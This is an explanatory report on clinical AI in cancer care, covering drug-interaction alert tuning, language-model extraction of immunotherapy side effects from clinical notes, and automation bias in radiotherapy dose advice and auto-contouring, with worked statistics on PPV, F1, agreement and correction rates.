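St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, which specialises in childhood cancer, reviewed its drug interaction alerts using a staff survey, a group of clinicians and records of which alerts people overrode most. According to St. Jude's *Customized drug interaction alerts address alert fatigue, protect patients* (2019), the team made 26 changes that affected 47% of alerts, and overrides fell by 40%.

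About a fifth of all alerts over three years warned that a drug might raise a patient's potassium level, which staff were already checking regularly. To separate likely risks from theoretical ones, the team replaced these with an alert that appears only if the patient's earlier tests showed a high level.

Removing an alert that clinicians usually override lowers the number of overrides even if they treat every other alert as before, so the 40% fall does not show that they became more attentive. To show that, the hospital would need to find that clinicians accepted more of the necessary alerts it had left unchanged.

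The children's cancer programme with the faulty trial alert removed the interruption. Staff now link each trial to its compatible chemotherapy plans, and the ordering screen lists those plans first. This makes the right choice easier, and the oncologist has no message to dismiss, but someone has to keep the links up to date.

Removing alerts can also hide dangers specific to cancer drugs. Intermountain Health in Utah had limited its interaction alerts to combinations that doctors should never use. Meara (2023), in *Optimizing Oncology Drug Interaction Alerts to Improve Patient Safety*, reports that a review of less severe categories found 134 interactions with arsenic trioxide, a leukaemia drug, and 122 between cancer drugs and medicines that can affect how the body processes them. The reviewers recommended turning on alerts for both groups. For methotrexate interactions, they recommended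 alerts only for intravenous orders, because doctors also prescribe the drug for conditions other than cancer.

A system that sends no alerts may have gaps in its rules. The ASCO Post's *Enhanced electronic module aims to prevent errors in oral chemotherapy prescribing* reports that software produced no alerts for interactions between oral chemotherapy and patients' other drugs in about 6,000 prescriptions. The usual outpatient rate of 2% to 3% would have produced 120 to 180. Weingart thought the most likely reason was that researchers had discovered few such interactions, but also questioned whether the software could detect them. An override rate cannot reveal missing alerts, because there is nothing to override. Staff would have to test the software with drug pairs known to be dangerous together.

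## Language models that search clinical notes for missed immunotherapy side effects

Hospitals need to find the harms that cancer treatment has already caused, and the evidence for many of them appears only in clinical notes. Several research groups have used language models to search these notes for immunotherapy side effects. The models find many events that diagnosis codes miss, but the main studies have not tested whether this helps clinicians act sooner.

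### Side effects that diagnosis codes miss

Checkpoint inhibitors can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs as well as tumours. Doctors call the resulting harm an immune-related adverse event. These events include inflammation of the skin (dermatitis), bowel (colitis), liver (hepatitis), lungs (pneumonitis) and thyroid (thyroiditis). Inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) is rarer but the most likely to kill.

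*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of patients who have an immune-related adverse event at up to 40%, while *irAE-GPT* (Bejan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts it between 74% and 90%. The difference probably depends on the drugs and on whether mild events count. Some events last for years. *Chronic Immune-Related Adverse Events Common After Adjuvant Anti–PD-1 Therapy for Melanoma* (Barbor, 2026) reports on patients who received one type of checkpoint inhibitor after surgery. Nearly half developed a chronic event, and more than a third still had symptoms or other effects after a median follow-up of over five years.

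Oncologists grade side effects using the US National Cancer Institute's Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events. Grade 1 is mild, 2 moderate, 3 severe, 4 life-threatening and 5 fatal. They use the grade to help decide whether to continue treatment, but it can be hard to assign. Gallifant and colleagues give the example of a patient who takes thyroid hormone because immunotherapy damaged the thyroid, which is a grade 2 event. If that patient is also in hospital, the event is grade 3 only when the thyroid problem caused or prolonged the stay.

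A diagnosis code may show that a patient has colitis but not what caused it. Bejan and colleagues note that specific codes for the side effects of checkpoint inhibitors became available only recently. In *Enhancing Precision in Detecting Severe Immune-Related Adverse Events* (2024), Sun, Heemelaar and colleagues reviewed 7,555 hospital admissions of patients who had received these drugs. Diagnosis codes identified 68.7% of the admissions caused by four types of immune-related event, and a language model identified 94.7%. Codes are probably even less complete for events that don't lead to a hospital stay.

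Experts who read the full record also disagree. In *Variation in the Assessment of Immune-Related Adverse Event Occurrence, Grade, and Timing*, Hsiehchen, Watters and colleagues (2019) found poor agreement on whether eight common events had occurred, how severe they were and when they began. In *Phenotyping Hepatic Immune-Related Adverse Events*, two clinicians agreed in 44 of 63 cases on whether the patient had had an event, and in only 9 of 19 on its grade. Researchers judge language models against human labels like these, so some apparent model errors may be errors in the labels.

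### How the Mass General Brigham system reads a note

Gallifant and colleagues built their system at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. It divides the task among several calls to the language model, which the researchers call agents:

1. **Splitting.** The system sends each note through six separate pipelines, one for each of the six conditions described above.
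2. **Detection.** The model decides whether the note describes the condition. It does this three times, and a judge model resolves any disagreement.
3. **Grading.** The model assigns a severity grade, again in three runs, and the system selects a consensus grade.
4. **Attribution.** In a single run, the model records whether the clinician who wrote the note blamed the checkpoint inhibitor.
5. **Certainty.** In another single run, the model records how sure the clinician was, from "unlikely" to "definite".

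The system does this separately for current and past events. Each note therefore gets 36 labels (six conditions, two time periods, and a grade, attribution and certainty for each). The system also copies the passages that support its labels, so a reviewer can check them without rereading the whole note.

### What repeated runs added

The researchers tested the system on 263 expert-labelled notes. They measured performance with F1, the combination of PPV and sensitivity also used in the breast cancer drift study. Using three runs and a judge instead of single runs raised F1 for detecting current events from 0.78 to 0.92 and the computing cost from 1.1 to 2.1 US cents per note.

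Taking the majority answer from repeated runs helps when errors are random. If each run had an independent 10% chance of error, the majority of three runs would be wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if the model misreads a sentence the same way each time, all three runs will give the same wrong answer.

Each of these F1 scores is also the average of two values, one for notes with the condition and one for notes without it. Most notes do not describe any given condition, and a system can easily score well on those. An average of 0.92 could come from 0.99 for notes without the condition and only 0.85 for notes with it.

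The score for exact grades was lower, at 0.66 for current events and 0.51 for colitis alone. It averages the scores for six classes, from grade 0 (no event) to grade 5, and the researchers gave a class a perfect 1.0 if it contained no notes. If two of the six classes were empty, an overall score of 0.66 would mean the other four averaged about 0.49. Most errors involved grades 2 and 3. Notes often lack the details that separate these grades, such as the number of daily bowel movements in colitis.

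A simple keyword search for 779 terms also detected side effects reasonably well, matching or beating some of the language models tested. A hospital that only wants a list of notes to review may not need a language model. But a keyword search cannot determine a side effect's grade or whether the clinician attributed it to the drug.

### Lower scores on live notes

From May to July 2025, the system ran in silent deployment. Each morning it processed new notes about patients who had received a checkpoint inhibitor within the past year, 884 notes in all. It scored lower on these notes than on the old ones, but the main figures for the two sets measure different things.

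| Notes | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 263 old notes | F1 for detection | 0.92 for current events, 0.91 for past events |
| 263 old notes | F1 for exact grade | 0.66 for current events, 0.76 for past events |
| 263 old notes | F1 for attribution | 0.92 for current events, 0.94 for past events |
| 884 live notes | F1 for detection, attribution and certainty combined | 0.72 for current events, 0.79 for past events |
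| 884 live notes | F1 for attribution | 0.77 |
| 884 live notes | Share of notes whose grades matched human review | 62% |

The abstract of the preprint, *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immunotherapy toxicities*, called the range of 0.72 to 0.79 "detection F1", which could lead readers to compare it directly with 0.92. According to the journal version, however, these scores combine three kinds of label. The 62% is another measure. If a match required all 12 grades for a note to be correct (six conditions in each of two time periods), a system that got 96% of individual grades right would match on about 61% of notes, assuming independent errors.

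The change of measure does not fully explain the fall. Attribution was scored separately for both sets of notes, and its score dropped from 0.92–0.94 to 0.77.

Gallifant and colleagues attribute the lower performance to changes in documentation and case mix. The live notes came from later years, used different templates and described a wider range of patients. These explanations are plausible, but the paper reports no test of them, and there are at least three others:

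- **Fewer events.** F1 depends on the event rate. With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, F1 for notes with the condition is 0.91 if 20% of notes describe it and 0.79 if 5% do, although the system is equally good at telling the notes apart.
- **Choice of system.** The researchers picked the best combination of model and design using the same 263 notes on which they reported its performance. The winner probably benefited from some luck that would not carry over to new notes.
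- **Less reliable labels.** Two people labelled the first 102 live notes and agreed closely. A single research assistant labelled the other 782.

The results compare old notes with live ones, so they also don't show drift, where a deployed model gets worse over time. The system may have performed at the lower level from its first day. To find the cause of the difference, the researchers could have the same people label a mix of old and live notes under the same rules, then compare sensitivity and PPV for each type of note.

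The software around a language model can change too. Gallifant, Kellogg and colleagues (2025) report in *A Field Guide to Deploying AI Agents in Clinical Practice* that monthly updates from suppliers made validation a continuing task. They spent less than 20% of their effort on the model and its prompts, and most of the rest on connecting data, checking results and organising oversight.

### A crossover study with 17 research staff

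Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether the system helps people who review notes for clinical trials. Sixteen research coordinators and one research nurse each labelled 20 notes, half with the system's suggestions and half without. The researchers randomised the order and which notes each person reviewed with help.

| | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per note | 428 seconds | 242 seconds |
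| Notes with all six current grades correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |
| Individual grades correct (current and past) | 80.0% | 84.3% |
| Individual attributions correct (current and past) | 86.4% | 92.8% |
| Agreement on current grades, first set of notes | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Agreement on current grades, second set of notes | 0.51 | 0.82 |

The median time per note fell by 43.5% when participants used the system. Some of the saving may come from its purpose-built screen, which had keyboard shortcuts and highlighted text. Participants used a spreadsheet when they worked without suggestions.

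The evidence that the system improved grading is weaker than the evidence that it improved attribution. Participants got all six current grades right for about 44 of 170 notes with the system and 33 of 170 without it. The odds ratio was 1.45 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 2.08), so the true effect could be close to zero. The rise in individual grade accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.79). Among the 14 participants whose accuracy differed, 8 did better with the system and 6 did worse.

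Even with help, participants made at least one grading error in three out of four notes. Each assisted review took about four minutes, which costs $3.36 at the participants' pay of $50 an hour. That is 160 times the computing cost, so if a hospital has people check every note, staff time will make up nearly all the cost of the reviews.

### Why agreement rose more than accuracy

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

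α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha rose sharply in both sets of notes, but grade accuracy rose by only about four percentage points.

Reviewers can agree with each other more often without grading side effects more accurately. Suppose a note describes grade 2 colitis but the system suggests grade 3. Of ten reviewers working alone, five might choose grade 2, three grade 3 and two grade 1. If nine of them accept the system's suggestion and one chooses grade 2, agreement rises but the number of correct answers falls from five to one.

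Gallifant and colleagues think reviewers probably anchored on the system's suggestions. They see a benefit in this, because registries and drug safety studies need consistent labels, but warn that reviewers may accept wrong suggestions without enough scrutiny. Their study could not separate the two effects, though the results suggest that both occurred. Attribution became more accurate as well as more consistent, so following the suggestions often led reviewers to the right answer. Grades also became more consistent, but their accuracy barely changed, which suggests that much of the extra agreement came from reviewers seeing the same suggestions.

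An earlier field study suggests the same thing. Two coordinators used the system on 299 notes, and their grades agreed more closely with the system's (an average kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, of 0.89) than with each other's (0.80). This could be because both relied on the system, or because the system was usually right and the coordinators made different mistakes.

Reliance on the system would probably do more harm in routine use than in the crossover study. The study's 20 notes came from the older collection, on which the system performed well, and more of its suggestions would be wrong on live notes. Planting known errors would measure this automation bias, as with the FAMOS X-ray readers.

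Agreement between staff and the system goes up if reviewers become less careful, so hospitals should not use it as their main measure of performance. A better check is to have staff label a random sample of notes without seeing the system's suggestions. The sample has to include notes in which the system found nothing, or the check will not find missed events. At 428 seconds each, 100 notes would take about 12 hours. A hospital could have these results within days, whereas Penn had to wait six months to learn whether a prediction of death was wrong.

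### High sensitivity with many false positives

Sun and colleagues' model illustrates why a sensitive tool can still produce mostly false positives. On average, each of the four conditions caused only 1.15% of admissions. Applying the study's average sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 admissions gives these counts for one typical condition:

| | Diagnosis codes | Language model |
|---|---|---|
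| Admissions with the event | 115 | 115 |
| Events found | 79 | 109 |
| Events missed | 36 | 6 |
| False positives | 751 | 623 |
| PPV | 9.5% | 14.9% |

Zitu, Manne and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy*, also give a PPV of about 15% for this model. They conclude that staff should treat its output as a prompt for review, not a final label.

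Even with that PPV, the model greatly reduces the work of counting past events. Manual review took an estimated 15 minutes per admission, so reviewing all 10,000 admissions would take 2,500 hours. Reviewing only the 732 that the model flagged would take 183 hours and miss about 6 of the 115 events. The same PPV would be much harder to accept if each flag interrupted a doctor.

irAE-GPT, the system that Bejan and colleagues tested, had a similar weakness. They used three OpenAI models on the records of 442 patients at Vanderbilt University, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and in trials by the drug company Roche. Sensitivity for individual events was 57%, 86% and 92% in the three groups, but PPV was only 41% to 42%. The San Francisco figure is especially telling, because every patient in that group had been in hospital with at least one immune-related event. A PPV from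 such a sample would normally be higher than in routine care.

The researchers examined 261 notes with false positives. In 71% of them, the patient had the problem, but the note gave another cause or didn't give one. In another 17%, the note described the event as only possible or hypothetical, or as happening to someone else. The remaining notes included 22 (8%) in which the model correctly found an event that the human annotators had missed.

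False positives also accumulate when a patient has many notes. At Vanderbilt, the average was 264 per patient. GPT-4o, the best of the three models, had a specificity of 98.9% for colitis in a single note. If errors were independent, a patient who never had colitis would still have a

1 − 0.989²⁶⁴ ≈ 95%

chance of at least one false positive. Bejan and colleagues dealt with this by requiring several positive notes before they counted an event. The best threshold for GPT-4o was 18 notes. They chose it using the same patients on whom they reported the results, so it may work less well elsewhere.

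### Side effects of CAR T-cell therapy

Models do better when doctors record a side effect in a standard way. In *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 on 4,762 notes from the 30 days after CAR T-cell therapy in 293 UCSF patients. Doctors watch these patients closely for cytokine release syndrome, the immune reaction that can look like sepsis, and for a form of nerve toxicity called ICANS. Both have their own grading scales.

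Two reviewers checked the model's output for 50 notes. They judged 97% of its grades for cytokine release syndrome and 91% of its ICANS grades accurate. When the researchers gave the model a list of 25 known side effects to identify, its accuracy was only 62%, and the reviewers often disagreed on whether it was right (kappa 0.40). The sample was small, and the reviewers judged the model's answers without first labelling the notes themselves, so those answers may have influenced their judgment.

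The wording of the question also changed the count. The model found ICANS in 102 patients when it searched for all 25 side effects, but in 132 when it searched for ICANS alone. For 55 of those 132 patients, at least one note recorded "grade 0", which means the patient did not have ICANS at that time. Some of them had it on other days, but the higher count may include people who never had it.

The notes can also be incomplete. Among patients with cytokine release syndrome, 62% had at least one mention of it without a grade. A better model could try to infer the grade, but only from symptoms recorded in the notes.

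*Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models* (Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 20 published sets of rules for finding drug-related lung disease in insurance claims. The language models improved the trade-off between positive predictive value (PPV) and the number of patients identified. Because all 309 patients already had a diagnosis code for lung disease, the study shows how well the models remove false cases, but not how many uncoded cases they could find.

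### Counting harms and alerting a clinician

All of these studies tested whether a model can extract side effects from notes that clinicians had already written, which is enough for research and drug safety. Mass General Brigham's *AI Drives New Approaches to Cancer* says a key aim of Sun and colleagues' tool was to help hospitals find immune-related events across thousands of admissions. Zitu, Manne and colleagues call its comparison with diagnosis codes prospective, but the main data came from admissions between 2011 and 2023.

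An alert has to reach a clinician while there is still time to change treatment. Gallifant and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their system processed new notes every day. But clinicians did not see its output, and the researchers did not measure how soon patients received steroids or whether they stopped immunotherapy or went into hospital. They suggest that the system could speed up recognition of myocarditis and pneumonitis, but provide no evidence that it does.

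The system's design may limit how much time it could save. It records what the clinician concluded about the cause, so clinicians have already recognised many of the events it finds, though these may be missing from a trial database or registry. If a note says that a patient has pneumonitis from immunotherapy and will start steroids, an alert the next morning adds nothing. An alert could be more useful when an emergency doctor records breathlessness without connecting it to a drug that an oncologist prescribed at another clinic.

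According to the field guide, the team first planned to process notes in real time, then chose daily runs because its first goal was to register patients in a research biobank within 96 hours. The database it used was updated about every 24 to 36 hours. Daily runs on data this old are fast enough for a biobank but may be too slow for myocarditis alerts. A rule that requires 18 positive notes, like the one for irAE-GPT, would be even less suitable for alerts.

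A tool for myocarditis comes closer to what a clinician would need. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (Zitu, Owen and colleagues, 2025) describes one with a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 95.4% within a day of hospital admission. If myocarditis caused 0.8% of admissions, as in Sun and colleagues' main data, the PPV would be about 14%, or six false alerts for each true one. That could be acceptable for a condition that can kill quickly, particularly if the first response is a simple blood test, but probably not for mild dermatitis.

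In August 2025, Zitu, Owen and colleagues knew of no tool for detecting immune-related adverse events that had been shown to work in a prospective trial. Zitu, Manne and colleagues later reviewed 19 oncology studies and found none that checked whether detecting an event's severity grade led to the right action, such as pausing treatment or reducing a dose.

Before starting a randomised trial, a hospital could run the system silently and compare, for each true event, the time of the first flag with the time when a clinician first suspected the side effect or ordered steroids. If most flags came later, as many correct sepsis alerts did in Houston, the tool would be useful for counting harms but not for preventing them. If many came earlier, the trial could test whether alerts lead to faster treatment and fewer hospital stays.

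## Radiotherapy advice and automatic contouring: relying on the tool too much or too little

Many radiotherapy tools propose a dose or an organ outline, and a clinician then accepts, changes or rejects it. Automation bias can lead the clinician to accept a wrong proposal. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, warns that this bias may be stronger when staff are tired or too few. The opposite problem is under-reliance, where the clinician rejects a correct proposal.

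### An experiment with dose advice

In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors respond to ARCliDS, a program that recommends a radiation dose for the rest of a patient's treatment based on how the patient has responded so far. Nine doctors, some still in training, assessed eight past patients with non-small cell lung cancer. Eight doctors assessed nine past patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a liver cancer.

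Lung patients usually receive 2 gray (Gy, the unit of radiation dose) in each of 30 sessions, and the doctors could choose a dose from 1.5 to 4 Gy for each of the last ten. Liver patients usually receive 10 Gy in each of five sessions, and the doctors could choose a dose from 1 to 15 Gy for each of the last two.

For each patient, the doctor first looked at the scans and treatment plan, entered a dose and rated their confidence in it. The program then showed its recommended dose, along with the estimated chances of controlling the tumour and of harming healthy tissue at every possible dose. The doctor entered a second dose and rated their trust in the recommendation. Doctors could not change their first answer.

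| | Lung | Liver |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 72 | 72 |
| Doses changed after advice | 41 (57%) | 34 (47%) |
| Lowest and highest share changed by one doctor | 0% and 100% | 22% and 67% |
| Changes that raised the dose | 31 of 41 | 9 of 34 |
| Correlation between size of change and distance from advice | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Correlation between trust and agreement with advice | 0.59 | 0.70 |

When doctors changed their dose, they usually moved it towards the recommended one. They tended to make larger changes when their first dose was further from the recommendation, and their final dose was closer to it when they trusted it more. They were generally more confident in doses near the standard one.

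Doctors' earlier beliefs also affected their decisions. One doctor never changed a lung dose and commented that several major trials had found no benefit from higher doses. In the liver cases, the same doctor lowered one dose from 7 to 4 Gy after the program recommended 4.2. Another doctor gave every lung recommendation the highest trust rating but never changed a dose, so a hospital cannot tell from stated trust who follows a tool's advice.

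The correlations of 0.53 and 0.60 probably exaggerate the effect of the advice, because both quantities are measured from the first dose. If that dose is unusually high, the recommendation will probably be lower, and so will any second attempt. Even if the two doses and the recommendation were unrelated numbers with the same spread, the correlation would be 0.5. The doctors were not choosing at random, since they left about half of the doses unchanged. But the study had no group that made a second decision without advice, so it is unclear how many of the changes doctors would have made anyway.

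### Why the experiment could not identify automation bias

To separate justified reliance from automation bias, researchers need to know whether the advice was better than the doctor's first choice:

| | Advice was better | Advice was worse |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed it | Justified reliance | Automation bias |
| Doctor kept the first dose | Under-reliance | Justified rejection |

The experiment showed whether doctors followed the advice, but not whether the advice was better. Each patient had received only one course of treatment, so nobody knows what another dose would have done.

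Niraula and colleagues instead scored each dose by multiplying the estimated chance of tumour control by the estimated chance of avoiding harm. When doctors changed a dose, this score rose by an average of only 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimates also came from ARCliDS. The researchers had trained it to choose doses that score well on this measure, so following its advice would tend to raise the score even if the estimates were wrong.

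One reason to doubt the liver estimates is that treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 patients in the data, so the program had few failures to learn from. It predicted a high chance of control at almost any dose, which made lower doses look nearly free of risk. The doctor who lowered the dose to 4 Gy noted that the estimated chance of control barely changed with dose. About three-quarters of the liver changes lowered the dose, and if the estimates were wrong, some of those changes resulted from automation bias. Niraula and colleagues report no evidence of over-reliance, but their study design could not have detected it.

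### How clinicians check automatic contours

A contouring model learns from scans on which experts have outlined the organs. It classifies each small block of a new scan as inside or outside an organ, and the software turns the result into an outline on every slice. A clinician then scrolls through the slices, redraws any border that looks wrong and approves the set.

Baroudi, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, report that automatic contouring software cuts contouring time by 20% to 40%. In *Contouring in transition*, a survey of 163 radiation oncologists and medical physicists in German-speaking countries, about two-thirds of respondents used such software routinely.

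Contouring errors matter because the planning software uses the contours to decide where the radiation should go. If the outline of an organ is too small, part of the organ loses its protection. If the outline of the target is too small, part of the tumour may get too little radiation. Large mistakes still occur, and *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* notes that software sometimes draws an organ in the wrong part of the body.

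Hospitals usually measure editing by comparing the automatic contour A with the approved contour B, for example with the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × (volume shared by A and B) / (volume of A + volume of B)

A value of 1 means the two are identical, and 0 means they do not overlap. A related measure, surface Dice, gives the share of the two surfaces that lie within a set distance of each other, such as 3 mm.

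### Tests with wrong contours

In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested how fully doctors correct a flawed contour. Thirteen doctors at University Hospital Essen in Germany worked on target contours for bladder cancer. Software had copied each contour from one scan to a later one in the same treatment session, guided partly by AI outlines of the bladder and rectum.

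The researchers chose 13 stretches of border where two algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm. They established the true position from nearby landmarks, such as bone. Each doctor corrected both versions in separate sessions, in random order, without knowing which algorithm had produced each one.

The outline that started further from the truth also ended further from it in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), which shows that the doctors did not fully correct every error. On average, 70% of the original error remained, so a border that was 10 mm off would still be 7 mm off after correction. The best doctor left 43% of the error and the worst left all of it. Doctors with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less experience.

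The doctors made larger adjustments to the worse version in 119 of the 169 comparisons, so they noticed many of the errors, but they didn't move the border far enough. Poor images alone cannot explain the result, because each doctor saw the same scans with both versions. However, a doctor who cannot see a border clearly may have good reason to stay close to the outline provided.

Guberina and colleagues also estimated that, with a 3 mm safety margin around the target, 5 of the 13 areas that the worse outline left out would have received less than 95% of the prescribed dose. Correction reduced this number to 3, and a 7 mm margin reduced it to 1. These areas typically made up only 1.4% of the target. The researchers deliberately chose places with large errors, so the study does not show how often such errors occur in practice.

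Reviewers can miss even errors that should be easier to see. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) deleted ten slices from a target contour and asked medical physicists to review it. None noticed the gap, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. In an earlier version of the test, which the team stopped because of a software fault, one physicist found one of two planted errors. Only four physicists took part, so the true detection rate could be well above zero.

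In the same study, five radiation therapists checked CT scans that contained three kinds of error. Four found and rejected all of them. The fifth pointed out every error aloud but was distracted and approved all the scans.

Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors*, tested a later stage of checking, in which five physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated prostate plans. Four plans had the wrong safety margin around the target. These were typing errors, not AI mistakes, so the study tests the review rather than the model. Two physicists never checked the margins and missed all four errors. The other three found all four but also flagged many correct plans.

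The wrong margins would have affected treatment. At least 98% of the target around the prostate should have received 57 Gy or more. With the wrong margins, the median dose reaching 98% of the correct target was 56.2 Gy.

### Wrong advice in diagnosis

An earlier experiment with mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

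| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience gave some protection, as it did in Essen, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The study compared right advice with wrong advice, so part of the difference may be because the right advice helped. The share of wrong suggestions was also much higher than a hospital would accept from a real product. Niraula and colleagues cite a skin cancer study in which faulty AI could also mislead clinicians at every level of experience.

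### Effects on dose and on patients

Automatic contours usually make little difference to the planned dose. In a review by Baroudi and colleagues, 78% of studies found no significant difference, or a very small one, between plans based on automatic and manual contours. The other 22% found a significant difference. The studies' averages can hide a rare, serious error in an individual patient.

In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) made new plans from manual contours, edited AI contours and an expert consensus. All the plans met the hospital's criteria, with no clinically significant differences in dose.

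There is much less evidence on patient outcomes. Baroudi and colleagues note a lack of extensive studies on whether automatic contouring changes tumour control or the risk of complications, and the studies that used wrong contours and plans did not follow patients' outcomes.

### Why fewer corrections can make a tool look better

Hospitals can easily count how often staff correct a tool, but the count depends on the staff as well as the tool:

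Correction rate = share of contours that are wrong × share of wrong contours that staff correct

Suppose a tool draws 100 contours a month and 10 are wrong. At first, clinicians correct 8 of them. A year later, they have come to trust the tool and correct only 4. The last column shows what happens if the tool also gets worse.

| | First month | A year later | A year later, with a worse tool |
|---|---|---|---|
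| Wrong contours | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Corrected | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong but approved | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Correction rate | 8% | 4% | 6% |

Three times as many wrong contours are reaching the treatment plans, but if the hospital uses corrections to measure the tool's errors, it will conclude that the tool has become twice as good. Even when the tool makes 50% more errors, its correction rate is still lower than at the start. A model warning triggered by a rising correction rate would not be sent in either case.

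Comparisons between automatic and approved contours have the same weakness. Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023) first tested a model on 20 past cases in *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*. The median Dice coefficient was 0.87 for the rectum and 0.93 for the bladder. Both medians rose to 0.98 after the hospital began using the model, although the model had not become more accurate. Planners were now starting from its contours and left 68% of rectum slices and 60% of bladder slices unchanged.

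As an independent check, three experts redrew 20 cases from scratch, half from before the model was introduced and half from after. The Dice coefficient between their rectum contours and those used for treatment was 0.88 before and 0.85 after, which was not a significant change. Abdulkadir and colleagues concluded that automation bias was present but did little harm. They found only four slices, in two patients, where a deviation had even a low probability of meaningfully affecting the dose.

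A fall in editing can also have good causes. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,255 patients at Imperial College Healthcare in London over 18 months. The share of contours that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Changes to the software and to local practice caused part of the rise, but the share also rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47% among organs that these changes did not affect.

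For those organs, the average surface Dice hardly changed, which suggests that staff had mostly stopped making small edits. They said they no longer adjusted borders when doing so would not affect the treatment plan. Mason and colleagues could not tell how much of the change was deliberate and how much was automation bias.

The audit was still useful because staff were correcting the more serious faults. It showed that, in one two-month period, the software had outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus in 5 of 11 patients. The hospital reported this to the manufacturer.

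Department-wide averages can hide one person who has stopped checking. *Monitoring Variations in the Use of Automated Contouring Software* (Nealon, Han and Kry, 2024) therefore tracked five treatment planners separately, using contours for 500 patients with head and neck cancer. Editing decreased over time in 27 of 150 charts (18%). This could indicate automation bias, but the contours may also have needed fewer changes. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (Wang, Xu and colleagues) found that an update to a rectal cancer model significantly reduced clinicians' workload.

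Agreement between doctors can mislead, as it did in the study of immunotherapy side effects. In the prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues, the average Dice coefficient between two oncologists' target contours rose from 0.78 to 0.89 when both started from AI contours. But for the target and the rectum, the edited AI contours were generally no closer to the expert consensus than the oncologists' hand-drawn ones.

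### Rejecting correct output

Under-reliance wastes time and can make treatment worse. The mammography experiment shows that it can occur alongside automation bias. When the suggestion was right, radiologists still gave the wrong rating for 18% to 20% of mammograms. Experience made little difference to these errors, although it clearly helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions.

Staff can make a good automatic contour worse by editing it. The audit at Imperial found cases in which staff had wrongly changed correct outlines of the heart and airways, although none affected treatment. Baroudi and colleagues describe a comparison in a lung cancer trial, where automatic contours gave an average heart dose 3 Gy higher than the trial's own contours. They also report that heart doses based on automatic contours correlated more strongly with survival than those based on manual ones, which suggests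 that the automatic contours were better. If so, a clinician who replaced them might underestimate the dose to the heart.

Reviewers can also raise too many objections. The three physicists who found every wrong margin in the study by Court and colleagues also flagged 6, 11 and 14 of the 16 plans with correct margins. One reason is that different planning programs draw the same margin slightly differently. If 2% of a hospital's plans had a wrong margin and the most accurate of these three checked them, only about 5% of the flagged plans would have a wrong margin. Staff might soon stop taking the objections seriously.

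It is harder to say whether doctors in the dose experiment relied on the advice too little. Two of them rejected all their lung recommendations, but they may have been right, given the trials that found no benefit from higher doses. Niraula and colleagues also cite a finding that medical professionals were more cautious about AI in a prospective study than with past cases. Experiments using past cases may therefore underestimate how often doctors rely on AI too little.

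A hospital cannot detect under-reliance from the correction rate, because the rate also includes unnecessary edits. Suppose clinicians first correct 8 of 10 wrong contours and needlessly redraw 12 of 90 correct ones. Later they correct 4 of 10 wrong contours and redraw 16 of 90 correct ones. The correction rate is 20% both times, although the clinicians have become worse at both tasks. To detect this, the hospital would have to measure the share of wrong contours that staff correct and the share of correct contours that they leave alone.

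### Recording a judgement before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is to have clinicians decide before they see the tool's decision. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this reduced over-reliance without making decisions less accurate. The dose experiment used this order for every patient, so it cannot show whether the order helped.

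For contouring, the clinician would first have to draw every organ by hand, so the tool would save no time. Karraz and Shahin also argue that this remedy does not work when a tool misses something, because the clinician receives no advice to prompt a second look. A hospital could instead ask for an independent reading of every scan, but then the tool would save no work.

### Showing where the model is uncertain

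In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four oncologists edited prostate and rectum contours for 35 patients. They repeated the task at least four weeks later, this time with a coloured map of the areas where the contouring model's output was uncertain.

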